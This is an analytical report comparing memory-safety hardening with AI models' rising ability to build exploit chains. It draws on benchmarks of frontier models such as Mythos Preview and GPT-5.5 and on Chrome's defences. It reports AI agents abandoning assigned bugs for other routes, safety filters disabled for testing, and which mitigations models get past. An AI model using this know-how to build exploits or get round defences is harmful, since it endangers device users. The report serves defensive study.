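# Whether memory-safety hardening will outpace AI gains in exploit chaining

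## Memory-safety bugs, exploit chains and how to compare the two trends

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory outside an object's bounds, or after the program has freed the object. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, rely on programmers to prevent these bugs, and across billions of lines of code, programmers sometimes make mistakes. An exploit is input or code that turns a bug into an effect an attacker wants, such as running the attacker's own code on someone else's phone. One exploited bug rarely gives full control of a modern phone or browser, so attackers exploit two or more in sequence, which is called an exploit chain.

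The exploit chains behind commercial spyware cost millions of dollars, according to *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple's account of the memory protection it introduced with the iPhone 17. Hardware makers and software vendors are raising that cost by making usable bugs rarer, while AI models are lowering it by making bugs cheaper to find and link.

### Spatial and temporal bugs

A pointer is a value that holds the address of something else in memory. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), an influential survey, traces every memory-safety exploit to a pointer that has become invalid in one of two ways. It can point outside its object (a spatial error) or to an object that no longer exists (a temporal error).

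A chat program might set aside 16 bytes for a user's name and copy in whatever name arrives without checking its length. A 24-byte name would fill the 16 bytes and overwrite the next 8, which might hold something unimportant or the address of a function that the program is about to call. This is called a spatial bug. Some spatial bugs only read memory. Heartbleed, for example, exposed cryptographic keys on web servers by copying out memory from beyond the end of a buffer.

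A temporal bug can arise in a browser that keeps an object in memory for each open tab, with two parts of the browser holding pointers to that object. When the user closes the tab, one part frees the object but the other keeps its old pointer. The allocator, which hands out memory, gives the freed space to the next request, perhaps for text from a web page. When the browser follows the old pointer, it treats the text as a tab object. Engineers call this a use-after-free, and it becomes exploitable when an attacker can influence what fills the freed space.

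Memory-safety bugs also occur when a program mistakes an object of one type for another or reads uninitialised memory, which it never filled in. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert), a successor to the 2013 survey, attributes about 10% of recent zero-days to uninitialised memory. A zero-day is a bug with no fix available when an attacker uses it; an n-day is a bug that the vendor has already fixed but that remains on devices without the update.

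### From a bug to running code

A newly found memory-safety bug usually gives an attacker little control. Writing eight bytes to the wrong place, for example, crashes a program far more often than it lets an attacker take over. The attacker has to turn the bug into a primitive, which is a reusable capability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address.

Szekeres and colleagues divide the route into six steps. The attacker makes a pointer invalid and gets the program to use it, which corrupts or leaks something in memory. If the attacker corrupts a code pointer (the address of instructions that the program will run), they must then know a useful address to put there, get the program to jump to it, and have something worth running at that address. The steps can also repeat, because a corrupted pointer causes another memory error when the program uses it, so one weak bug can give the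 attacker a progressively stronger position.

Each step has its own defences, and attackers have responded to each defence by changing techniques. Processors can mark a page of memory as writable or executable but never both, which stopped attackers from simply injecting code and jumping to it. They turned to stitching together fragments of code already inside the program. Control-flow integrity, which checks that jumps go only where the source code allows, limits this technique. A data-only attack avoids the check because it changes the program's data without redirecting which code runs. The 2013 survey gives the example of a variable that records whether a user is an administrator. If an attacker changes its value, the program's legitimate code gives them administrator access.

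With address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the operating system loads a program's code and data at random addresses each time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite a pointer does not know what address to write. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. But the contents of a region keep their positions relative to one another, so one leaked pointer can reveal where everything in that region is. This makes a bug that only reads memory useful to an attacker who also has one that writes it. Jacobs and colleagues point out that researchers needed more than a decade to show that randomising code could not, alone, stop attackers from reusing it. They also describe a line of work on bounds checks that covered only writes, on the mistaken assumption that bad reads could not corrupt anything. A bad read can load the wrong value, which the program then uses as if it were correct.

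Exploitation is therefore a matter of degree. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades attempts to exploit V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, on a scale of 16 capabilities in five tiers. The scale starts with reaching the faulty code, then moves to triggering the bug, building primitives that work only inside the memory area where V8 confines its own objects, reading and writing memory across the whole process, and finally running code of the attacker's choice. A tool that produces hundreds of crashes may still score near the bottom of this scale.

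### Why one bug is seldom enough

An attacker who runs code inside a process can do only what that process is allowed to do. A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps those permissions to a minimum, and it still confines the program after the attacker takes it over.

In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how Chromium is split into two parts. A rendering engine parses pages, runs scripts and decodes images, and it runs in a sandbox because this content is untrusted. A separate "browser kernel" handles files, the network and saved passwords. To estimate the benefit, the researchers sorted a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari by where each would have fallen in Chromium. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been in the rendering engine, where the attacker would need another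 bug to escape the sandbox and reach the user's files.

How many more bugs an attacker needs depends on how well sandboxes and similar barriers hold up. In a 2012 Google hacking contest, an entrant known as Pinkie Pie needed six bugs to break out of Chrome's sandbox, according to Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, reports several chains of three or more bugs, most visibly on phones.

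Project Zero (2026), Google's in-house team of bug hunters, needed only two flaws to take over the kernel (the core of the operating system) of a Pixel 9 phone without any action by its owner. The first was in a Dolby audio decoder, which Android runs on incoming voice messages to transcribe them, and the second was in a driver called BigWave. The team published how long the work took, so this is one of the few exploit chains with a reliable measure of the effort involved.

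| | Dolby decoder bug | BigWave driver bug |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 3 weeks | about 4 weeks, to build an analysis tool |
| Finding the bug | under 2 days | under 1 day |
| Building the exploit | 8 person-weeks | 3 weeks, for a basic proof of concept |
| Extra time had a missing defence worked | at least 1 person-month | about 6 weeks |

The last row covers two protections that Android documents but that were missing or ineffective on this phone. The decoder lacked its filter on requests to the operating system, and kernel ASLR has been ineffective on Pixels because of a problem known since 2016. If both had worked, they would have roughly doubled the eleven weeks spent building exploits. Project Zero adds that it might not have pursued the driver bug at all if kernel ASLR had been effective.

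### What hardening changes

Hardening can reduce the number of bugs in software, reduce the number that attackers can exploit, or put existing protections on more devices. A vendor can do well on one of these measures while neglecting another.

Rust is the main tool for reducing memory-safety bugs. Its compiler rejects code that could leave a bad pointer behind, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. Code written in safe Rust is mostly free of the bugs described above, but the old C and C++ code around it still has them.

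Mitigations leave a bug in place and make it harder or impossible to exploit. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) checks a small tag on each pointer against a tag on the memory it reaches. CHERI, a processor design, attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer and enforces them in hardware. Simple software checks can be just as effective against a particular bug. Apple compiles the same Dolby decoder with an option that inserts bounds checks, and Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. The team also judges that Apple's memory tagging alone would not have stopped that bug, because the decoder manages its own memory in a way the system allocator does not track.

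A hardened allocator is a software mitigation. Ordinary allocators are designed for speed and pack memory tightly, so an attacker can often place a useful object beside a faulty one or in the space left by a freed one. A hardened allocator makes this more difficult. It may keep objects of different sizes or types in separate regions, put inaccessible guard pages around large allocations, randomise where the next object goes, and delay the reuse of freed memory. Scudo, the default allocator on Android since version 11, does much of this and also stores a checksum in front of each allocation to reveal tampering. LLVM's official documentation, *Scudo Hardened Allocator*, describes several limitations. Scudo detects a damaged header only when it next reads that header, it depends on ASLR working, and its delay on reuse is off by default because it slows programs and uses more memory. Apple's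 allocators separate objects by type, but they can enforce the separation only in units of a 16-kilobyte page. This leaves small neighbouring objects of the same type exposed to each other, so Apple protects them with memory tagging.

Neither kind of hardening protects a phone unless it is switched on. Pixel phones have had MTE hardware since the Pixel 8, but Project Zero notes that Google enables the feature only for users who opt into a special protection mode. Slow updates also leave phones unprotected. The Dolby flaw was public for 82 days before Pixel phones received a fix.

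### A cost model

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented unless a source is named. Suppose an attacker spends *c* to test one candidate bug, including the attempt to build an exploit from it, and a share *q* of candidates survives the defences. The attacker tests 1/*q* candidates on average to find one that works, so each link in the chain costs about *c*/*q*. If *c* is $1,000 and *q* is 1 in 50, a link costs $50,000 and a chain of three costs $150,000.

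If a new mitigation cuts *q* tenfold, to 1 in 500, the link costs $500,000. If AI then cuts *c* tenfold, to $100, the cost returns to $50,000 and neither side has gained. But if a mitigation cuts *q* to zero, no reduction in *c* will make the link possible.

This is why it helps to distinguish friction from a hard barrier. Friction raises *c* by making an attack slower or more tedious, but cheap machine labour removes the tedium. A hard barrier stops the attack unless the attacker has another suitable flaw, so it lowers *q* or adds a link to the chain. The six weeks that kernel randomisation would have added to Project Zero's work were friction, though friction can be enough against a team with a deadline.

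Measured values for *c* have begun to appear. In tests by Lee and Brumley, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available at the time, achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of 41 V8 bugs, with three attempts at each bug and an average cost of $203.93 per attempt. That comes to about $1,400 for each bug exploited, compared with the $10,000 a Google programme pays for the first working exploit of such a bug. The $1,400 figure is a lower bound, because the bugs were n-days and the model was given the patch, and it covers only one link, because the task did not require escaping Chrome's outer sandbox.

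Measuring *q* requires comparing the same bug with a defence on and off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real bugs for this purpose, with switches for ASLR, V8's internal sandbox and stack canaries, which are secret values that reveal when something has overwritten a function's return address.

Attackers are limited by the supply of bugs as well as by money. If each of *n* candidate bugs for a link has an independent chance *q* of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If a chain needs three independent links, the chance of completing it is that probability cubed.

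| Share surviving (*q*) | Candidates per link (*n*) | Chance of one link | Chance of three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 1 in 50 | 100 | 87% | 65% |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 500 | 1,000 | 86% | 65% |

Going from 20 candidates to 100 multiplies the attacker's chance of a full chain by about eighteen. A tenfold fall in *q* then cancels that gain, and easier testing cannot restore it unless there are also ten times as many bugs to test. AI that finds new bugs therefore helps an attacker in a different way from AI that exploits known ones. Rust reduces *n*, the number of bugs available to the attacker, which memory tagging does not do. Defenders also reduce *n* when they find and fix bugs first.

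### Where the model fails

The calculation assumes that *q* is the same for every bug. In fact *q* differs from one component to the next, and attackers can choose which components to target, although Apple's description of memory-safety bugs as interchangeable gives the assumption some support. Suppose that *q* is 1 in 25 in half of a phone's components and zero in the rest, so that the average is still 1 in 50. An attacker who knows which half is weaker, and takes all 20 candidates per link from it, completes a three-link chain 17% of the time instead of 4%. Android's drivers look like one such weaker area. Project Zero counts 16 driver bugs that Google has caught attackers using since 2023.

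Links are not independent either. If the same trick for getting past a defence is used in all three links, they all work or all fail, and the 4% in the table's top row becomes 33%. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. Apple says it could not rebuild any of the real chains it tried against its new protections. It adds that breaking one step often ruins the whole plan and leaves most of the other parts useless. In that case a failed link costs much more than *c*/*q*.

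*c* also isn't constant, because techniques and tools carry over from one chain to the next. Much of Project Zero's effort on the Dolby bug was one-time work that the team expects to help later research, so the second chain should take less effort than the first. A vendor can reverse this by changing the allocator or the hardware, which makes everyone's tools less useful at the same time.

The most awkward problem for the comparison is that *q* depends on the attacker. Lee and Brumley gave eight publicly available models the same 41 bugs, with the same defences switched on, and in the main test none of them managed to run its own code. Their *q* was therefore zero, compared with 44% for Mythos Preview. A defence that seems to block attacks completely in one year's tests may only slow down the next year's model. Only an argument about how the defence works, not a record of failed attempts,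 can show in advance which it will do.

### Two questions

One question is whether hardening reduces the number of bugs and the share that remains exploitable faster than AI lowers the cost of testing bugs and finds new ones. The answer may differ for an iPhone with memory tagging, an Android phone with tagging switched off and a server running decades-old C.

The other question is whether attackers are still limited by the difficulty of building chains. Memory-safety bugs made up only about 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025, and many break-ins needed no chain. An intruder who can enter a company through one flaw in its firewall is unaffected if phone exploits become ten times more expensive. A spyware vendor whose customers want the contents of a particular person's phone has fewer ways to avoid that expense.

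## How well AI models build exploits with defences switched on

ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues) and ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) came out in May 2026. ExploitGym tests the same bugs with defences off and on, while ExploitBench keeps them on throughout and records how far each attempt gets.

Claude Mythos Preview exploited the most bugs in both. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. Its skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for limiting access, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026).

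### ExploitGym: the same bugs with defences off and on

Of ExploitGym's 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, such as the video decoder FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each bug, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The agent has two hours to get its own code running on a separate target. It proves this by fetching a secret that only code with extra privileges can read.

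The exploit also has to use the bug the agent was given. A second AI agent, the judge, checks this by reading a record of the attempt. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts every time, while the other, based on Claude, wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so their totals may be slightly high.

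With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The researchers then re-ran each model's successes with the defences on.

| Exploits with defences off → on | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
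| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 exploited 12, 7 and 4 bugs with the defences off, and none with them on.

The defences cut every model's total by more than two-thirds, but they cut the stronger models' totals least. Between the tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (dated 5 March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (dated 23 April), the number of exploits roughly doubled with the defences off (from 54 to 120) and rose sevenfold with them on (from 3 to 21). Three exploits are too few to give a reliable growth rate, but if the pattern holds, the same defences will stop a smaller share of each new model's exploits.

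On the benchmark, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per attempt, so its 898 attempts cost about $31,000, or $260 for each bug exploited with the defences off. If it had attempted all 898 with the defences on, at the same price, and succeeded only on the same 21, each exploit would have cost about $1,500. On this rough estimate, the defences made a link in the cost model nearly six times as expensive, though still cheap by the standards of commercial spyware.

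These tests measured what the models could do without their usual safety filters, which OpenAI and Anthropic disable for approved security researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

### What the re-runs leave out

ExploitGym tests defences that most vendors already had. For ordinary programs, its switches turn ASLR (from around 2001) and stack canaries (from around 1998) on or off. For V8, they control ASLR and V8's internal heap sandbox, which has been on by default since 2024. For the kernel, they control KASLR (ASLR for the kernel) and access to user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary program some administrator-like powers in a private environment. Those powers let the program reach more of the kernel's code, so turning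 the feature off puts some bugs out of reach.

Wang and colleagues did not test MTE, CHERI or Rust, so their results can't show whether the newest hardening is keeping up with AI, but they do give a baseline that it has to improve on.

The totals with defences on are too low because the researchers re-ran only the tasks that a model had already solved, so a bug that it missed through bad luck in the first round was not tried again. AI agents also don't behave identically each time, so some of the 157 successful attempts would probably have failed on a second try even with the defences still off. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three attempts on the bugs it could exploit. If it was similarly erratic on ExploitGym, about a third of the 157 exploits would have failed on a second try with the defences off, leaving about 105. The defences would then have cut the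 total by 57% instead of 71%.

That calculation is only illustrative, because the two benchmarks differ. Repeat runs with the defences off, used as a control, would have settled the question.

The 45 survivors do not mean that the other 853 bugs are safe, either. Nobody knows how many of the 898 bugs are exploitable, since ExploitGym does not have a working exploit for every task. Each model also had only one attempt. In longer, six-hour runs with the defences off, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. Including these longer runs, the number of bugs exploited by at least one model rose to 239.

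Real attackers also don't care which bug they use. Counting any route to the secret, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. The agents often noticed a more useful bug near the one they were studying and switched to it. In a few cases they decided the assigned bug was not exploitable and looked for new ones elsewhere in the program.

The V8 tests are easier for the attacker in one important way, because the target is a standalone version of V8 that runs scripts from a command line, with no outer Chrome sandbox to escape.

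In one of the V8 cases, GPT-5.4 began with a bug that crashed only a debugging version of V8. The ordinary version responded to the same input with a harmless error message. The model found the cause of the crash and used the bug to achieve full code execution, but only with the defences off. With them on, ASLR kept it from finding the memory addresses it needed, and sandboxing blocked the later stages of the exploit.

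### ExploitBench: where attempts stall

ExploitBench gives a model three attempts at each bug. An attempt lasts up to 300 turns, and each turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. The model receives the patch but no input that triggers the bug, and it attacks a default build of V8 with the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries on.

The benchmark's ladder of 16 capabilities makes it possible to see which part of the job stops each model.

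| Bugs, out of 41, on which the model… | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| built primitives inside V8's heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| built primitives that work outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three public models in the table often gained some control inside the heap sandbox but almost never got out. More turns would probably not have helped them much, because Lee and Brumley found that failed attempts ended at many different points rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of the 35 bugs where it had built primitives inside the sandbox, and ran its own code on 18 of those.

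The weaker models did best on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled code in a browser, because that code is fairly self-contained. They did badly on bugs in the compilers that speed up JavaScript, where a model has to reason about several stages of optimisation and their timing. Mythos Preview's 18 exploits covered both types of bug.

For the lower steps, the benchmark records which code ran and compares the vulnerable version of V8 with the patched one. To get credit for building primitives or running code, an exploit must pass three rounds of random challenges built into V8, each with a different memory layout. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that hard-coded an address that a model had leaked or guessed earlier, and all of them failed when the layout changed.

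Lee and Brumley also tested whether the software around a model affects its results. In one variant, the software automatically prompted the models to continue or to consolidate their progress. With these prompts, Mythos Preview escaped the heap sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. In another variant, GPT-5.5 worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ran its own code on one bug, at a cost of $17.80. No other public model did so in any variant. Cheng and colleagues, writing a week after the paper, report that the online leaderboard credits this setup with two bugs.

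One of Mythos Preview's exploits surprised the people who built the benchmark. The public exploits for that bug worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed a more reliable approach with the developer of one, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview made that approach work.

### Why the two benchmarks are hard to compare

Mythos Preview exploited 17 V8 bugs on ExploitGym with the defences on (9% of the bugs in that benchmark) and 18 on ExploitBench (44%).

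| | ExploitGym (V8 part) | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bugs | 185 | 41 |
| Help for the model | description and triggering input | description and patch |
| Limit | two hours, one attempt | 300 turns, three attempts |
| Defences | off, then on for solved tasks | always on |
| Software around the model | its developer's coding tool | the same simple program for every model, in the main test |
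| Proof of success | a secret fetched with extra privileges | a random challenge that only injected or reused machine code can meet |

The choice of bugs probably explains much of the gap. Many of ExploitGym's V8 bugs come from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated crash-finding system, and Wang and colleagues note that such crashes are often shallow or hard to exploit. ExploitBench takes its bugs from the V8 Exploit Tracker, according to Cheng and colleagues, and each one qualifies for Google's exploit bounty. Allowing three attempts instead of one also gives a model more chances to succeed.

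The share of exploits that fail at V8's defences is a more informative comparison. Lee and Brumley treat an ExploitGym success with the defences off as roughly equivalent to building primitives inside the heap sandbox on their own ladder. On that basis, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits got past the defences on ExploitGym (45%), compared with 18 of 35 on ExploitBench (51%). These rates are closer than would be expected given how differently the teams set up their tests, but both suggest that V8's defences stop about half of Mythos Preview's otherwise successful exploits.

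### The chains Mythos Preview built

Both benchmarks start from a known bug, but an attacker who wants a new exploit chain also has to find the bugs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic had the model both find bugs and exploit them. The team gave it real software with the defences on and, in most cases, a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw.

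On Linux, Mythos Preview produced nearly a dozen working exploits that chained two, three or sometimes four bugs. Each gave an ordinary user's program full control of the machine. In one case, the model used one bug to get past KASLR and another to read an important piece of kernel data. A third let it write to memory the kernel had already freed, which gave it administrator access.

The model also found and exploited bugs in every major browser. One exploit chained four bugs and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. For several browsers, the model found the bugs and built the first stage by itself, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to increase the damage the exploit could do. One result was a web page that, when someone visited it, could write to the operating system's kernel. Because researchers helped, this result doesn't show that the model could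 have built the whole chain alone.

The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel bugs from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half of them. In another test, the team asked models to exploit bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

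Building an exploit took less security expertise than it used to. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

Carlini and colleagues also report cases where Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit. It found many bugs in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, which the team attributes to the kernel's layers of defence. The model also found a bug in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on shared hardware. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the bug was in a section where the language's checks do not apply. It allowed a write outside an object's bounds, which Mythos Preview could not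 turn into a working exploit.

FreeBSD, another operating system, provides a contrast with Linux. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD's file-sharing server and exploited it without help, gaining full control of the machine over the network. The attack needed only one memory-safety bug because the relevant defences were missing. FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's address, and its compiler setting had left the faulty function without a stack canary, though someone reading the source code might have assumed there was one.

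### Friction and hard barriers

Based on these results, Carlini and colleagues think that defences that work mainly by slowing attackers down may lose much of their value against models running at large scale. They think hard barriers remain important, such as KASLR and the rule that memory can be writable or executable but never both.

The prediction about friction has good support. Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. The plan that Lee had dismissed as too complex is another example. It was possible but required more patience and precision than two experts thought worthwhile.

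Hard barriers are more difficult to identify, as KASLR shows. Carlini and colleagues call it a hard barrier because an attacker who can write to kernel memory needs a second bug to learn where to write. But KASLR would have added only about six weeks to Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9, so it looks like friction.

KASLR can be a hard barrier or just friction, depending on the attacker. It completely blocks an attacker who has a single write bug and no way to find a leak. For an attacker who can usually find a leak, it adds the work of finding one. That work shrinks as models get better at finding bugs, so AI can turn KASLR from a hard barrier into friction even if KASLR doesn't change.

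An address leak need not come from a memory-safety bug. Mythos Preview found one way past KASLR in code that deliberately gives ordinary programs a kernel address. Tagging memory or rewriting that code in Rust would not remove such a flaw, because the code works as its author intended. Some ExploitGym agents used side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through the time an operation takes.

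On ExploitGym, the kernel's defences stopped a smaller share of exploits than those of V8 or ordinary programs. Across all seven models, 12 of 36 kernel exploits (33%) survived with the defences on, compared with 20 of 87 for V8 (23%) and 37 of 246 for ordinary programs (15%). The kernel's defences include KASLR, one of the two examples of a hard barrier. If KASLR were reliably hard to pass, few kernel exploits should have survived.

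This is weak evidence about KASLR itself. The kernel numbers are small, several models may have exploited the same bug, and each total reflects two defences together. Whether KASLR is a hard barrier also seems to depend on whether the attacker is local or remote. An agent in these tests starts with a program already running on the target machine, which gives it many ways to look for a leak, while a remote attacker sees only what the machine sends back over the network. That may be why Mythos Preview could build local exploits for Linux but no remote ones, and why its remote attack on FreeBSD worked when the kernel's addresses were predictable.

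How well V8's heap sandbox stops AI-built exploits seems to depend on the model. On ExploitGym, none of GPT-5.4's V8 exploits still worked with the defences on, but nearly half of Mythos Preview's did. Some agents escaped the sandbox using techniques that human researchers had already published. Later attackers can apply such a technique without having to discover it themselves, until the vendor closes the gap.

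Giving a model much more time would be one way to distinguish the two kinds of defence. If a defence only adds friction, the model should gradually exploit more bugs, while a hard barrier should leave some that it can't exploit however long it tries. ExploitGym's six-hour runs can't test this because the defences were off. ExploitBench gives a partial answer. Cheng and colleagues doubled the attempts per bug to six by combining Mythos Preview's results from the main test and the variant with extra prompts, but the number of bugs on which it ran its own code rose only from 18 to 21. It failed all six attempts on each of the other 20 bugs, though some of them may not be exploitable by anyone.

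The distinction is useful, but a defence's name doesn't reliably show which category it belongs to. Its strength depends on whether an attacker needs another flaw to get past it and, if so, how easily they can find one. A barrier that requires a rare type of flaw to bypass should hold up better against AI than one that requires a common type.

### Newer models and the open-weight lag

Scores for models released since May 2026 are scarce. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, at 78% on ExploitBench. The site describes this as the share of challenges in which the model captured the target, which would mean 32 of the 41 bugs. But ExploitBench's leaderboard also reports the average number of capabilities a model reached, out of 16. If the 78% refers to that average, it includes partial progress and can't be compared with Mythos Preview's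 18 bugs.

For most attackers, the best model matters less than the best one they can use freely. The company that runs a closed model can filter requests and ban users, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer permanently loses that control.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, including exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it reached only the level of Opus 4.5. Those networks had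 no active defenders, and neither set of tests measured memory-safety exploits separately.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 bugs with the defences off and none with them on. If GLM-5.2 is about equally good at building exploits, ordinary defences would still have stopped nearly everything a freely available model could do in summer 2026.

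Open-weight models may matter sooner for their low cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could use a cheap model to sort through large numbers of candidate bugs and save an expensive one for the most promising.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on an index that combines several cyber benchmarks (*Open-weight models*). In an analysis of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI explains that ExploitBench and ExploitGym helped the index reveal a large jump in exploitation that earlier tests had hidden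 because the leading models were already close to the maximum score.

If the lag stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April abilities in October or November 2026. AISI cautions that the past lag can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027, but didn't specify that they would be open-weight.

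Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Firefox's developers publish changes to the source code before they ship the next version, and the changes show where the bugs are. GLM-5.3 produced exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 per exploit, and each needed only one click from the victim. This is hard to reconcile with GLM-5.3 having the ability of a model from early 2026, when Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit Firefox's JavaScript engine. The tests used different bugs and may have allowed very different amounts of effort, but a model that lags on average across many cyber tasks can evidently still build serious exploits for a particular program.

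## Chrome: hardened allocators, sandboxes and an AI-assisted five-bug chain

A malicious web page in Chrome first reaches V8, which runs inside a renderer process. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker has to get past four more defences. Three are specific to Chrome: V8's heap sandbox, an allocator called PartitionAlloc, and MiraclePtr, which stops the program from reusing freed memory while old pointers to it remain. The fourth is the operating system's sandbox around the whole process.

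Alisa Esage, who teaches browser exploitation, spent several weeks in early 2026 finding Chrome bugs and writing exploits for them. The bugs were in the renderer, the network service and the browser process, which is the privileged part that Barth and colleagues called the browser kernel. Esage (2026) describes which defences hindered her.

### The V8 heap sandbox

Many JavaScript objects, such as array buffers, hold the address of further data. Attackers with a V8 bug used to forge such an object with an address of their choice, which let ordinary JavaScript read and write anywhere in the process. One good V8 bug was often enough to take over the renderer, because the attacker could use it first to find where things were in memory, defeating ASLR, and then to run code.

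The heap sandbox removes those addresses. V8 keeps most JavaScript objects in a reserved 4-gigabyte region and stores many of the pointers between them as offsets within that region. An object that refers to something outside the region, such as compiled code, holds an index into a table that is also outside. An attacker who corrupts the object can change the index, but only to select a different entry in the table.

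According to Esage, this made ASLR hard to defeat in the renderer once again, because a typical V8 bug no longer reveals addresses outside the region. The publicly known sandbox bypasses all relied on mistakes in the sandbox's own code. Esage looked at most of them, including more than 80 issues from 2025, and found that Chrome's developers had systematically eliminated the patterns behind them. Esage's own renderer exploit still escaped the sandbox, using an unusual type of V8 bug that the sandbox does not fully cover.

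Google pays researchers for new bypasses. In November 2024 it also published past reports so that others could learn the known techniques, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. Publishing them helps defenders as long as everyone runs a recent version of Chrome.

### PartitionAlloc

Chrome's C++ code gets its memory from PartitionAlloc, a hardened allocator, while V8 manages JavaScript objects separately. PartitionAlloc rounds each request up to one of a fixed set of sizes and gives each size its own stretches of memory, so an attacker can't easily put a small object where a large one used to be. It places inaccessible guard pages around these stretches, keeps its own records in a separate area and scrambles the pointers that link free slots.

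The version of Chrome that users run lacks some protections. In Chrome 148, the stable version in June 2026, Esage found no randomisation of the order in which PartitionAlloc reuses free slots. Only debugging builds include a 16-byte marker that can reveal an overflow.

One of Esage's bugs couldn't be exploited because of a feature that Google added for speed. Each thread in Chrome keeps its own list of memory slots that it has recently freed. To exploit a use-after-free, an attacker has to fill the freed slot before the program uses it again, and other threads can't easily reach a slot on a thread's private list. In Esage's bug, the thread did too little between freeing the memory and using it again for an attacker to fill the slot. Esage says the bug would have been exploitable without the private lists.

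### MiraclePtr

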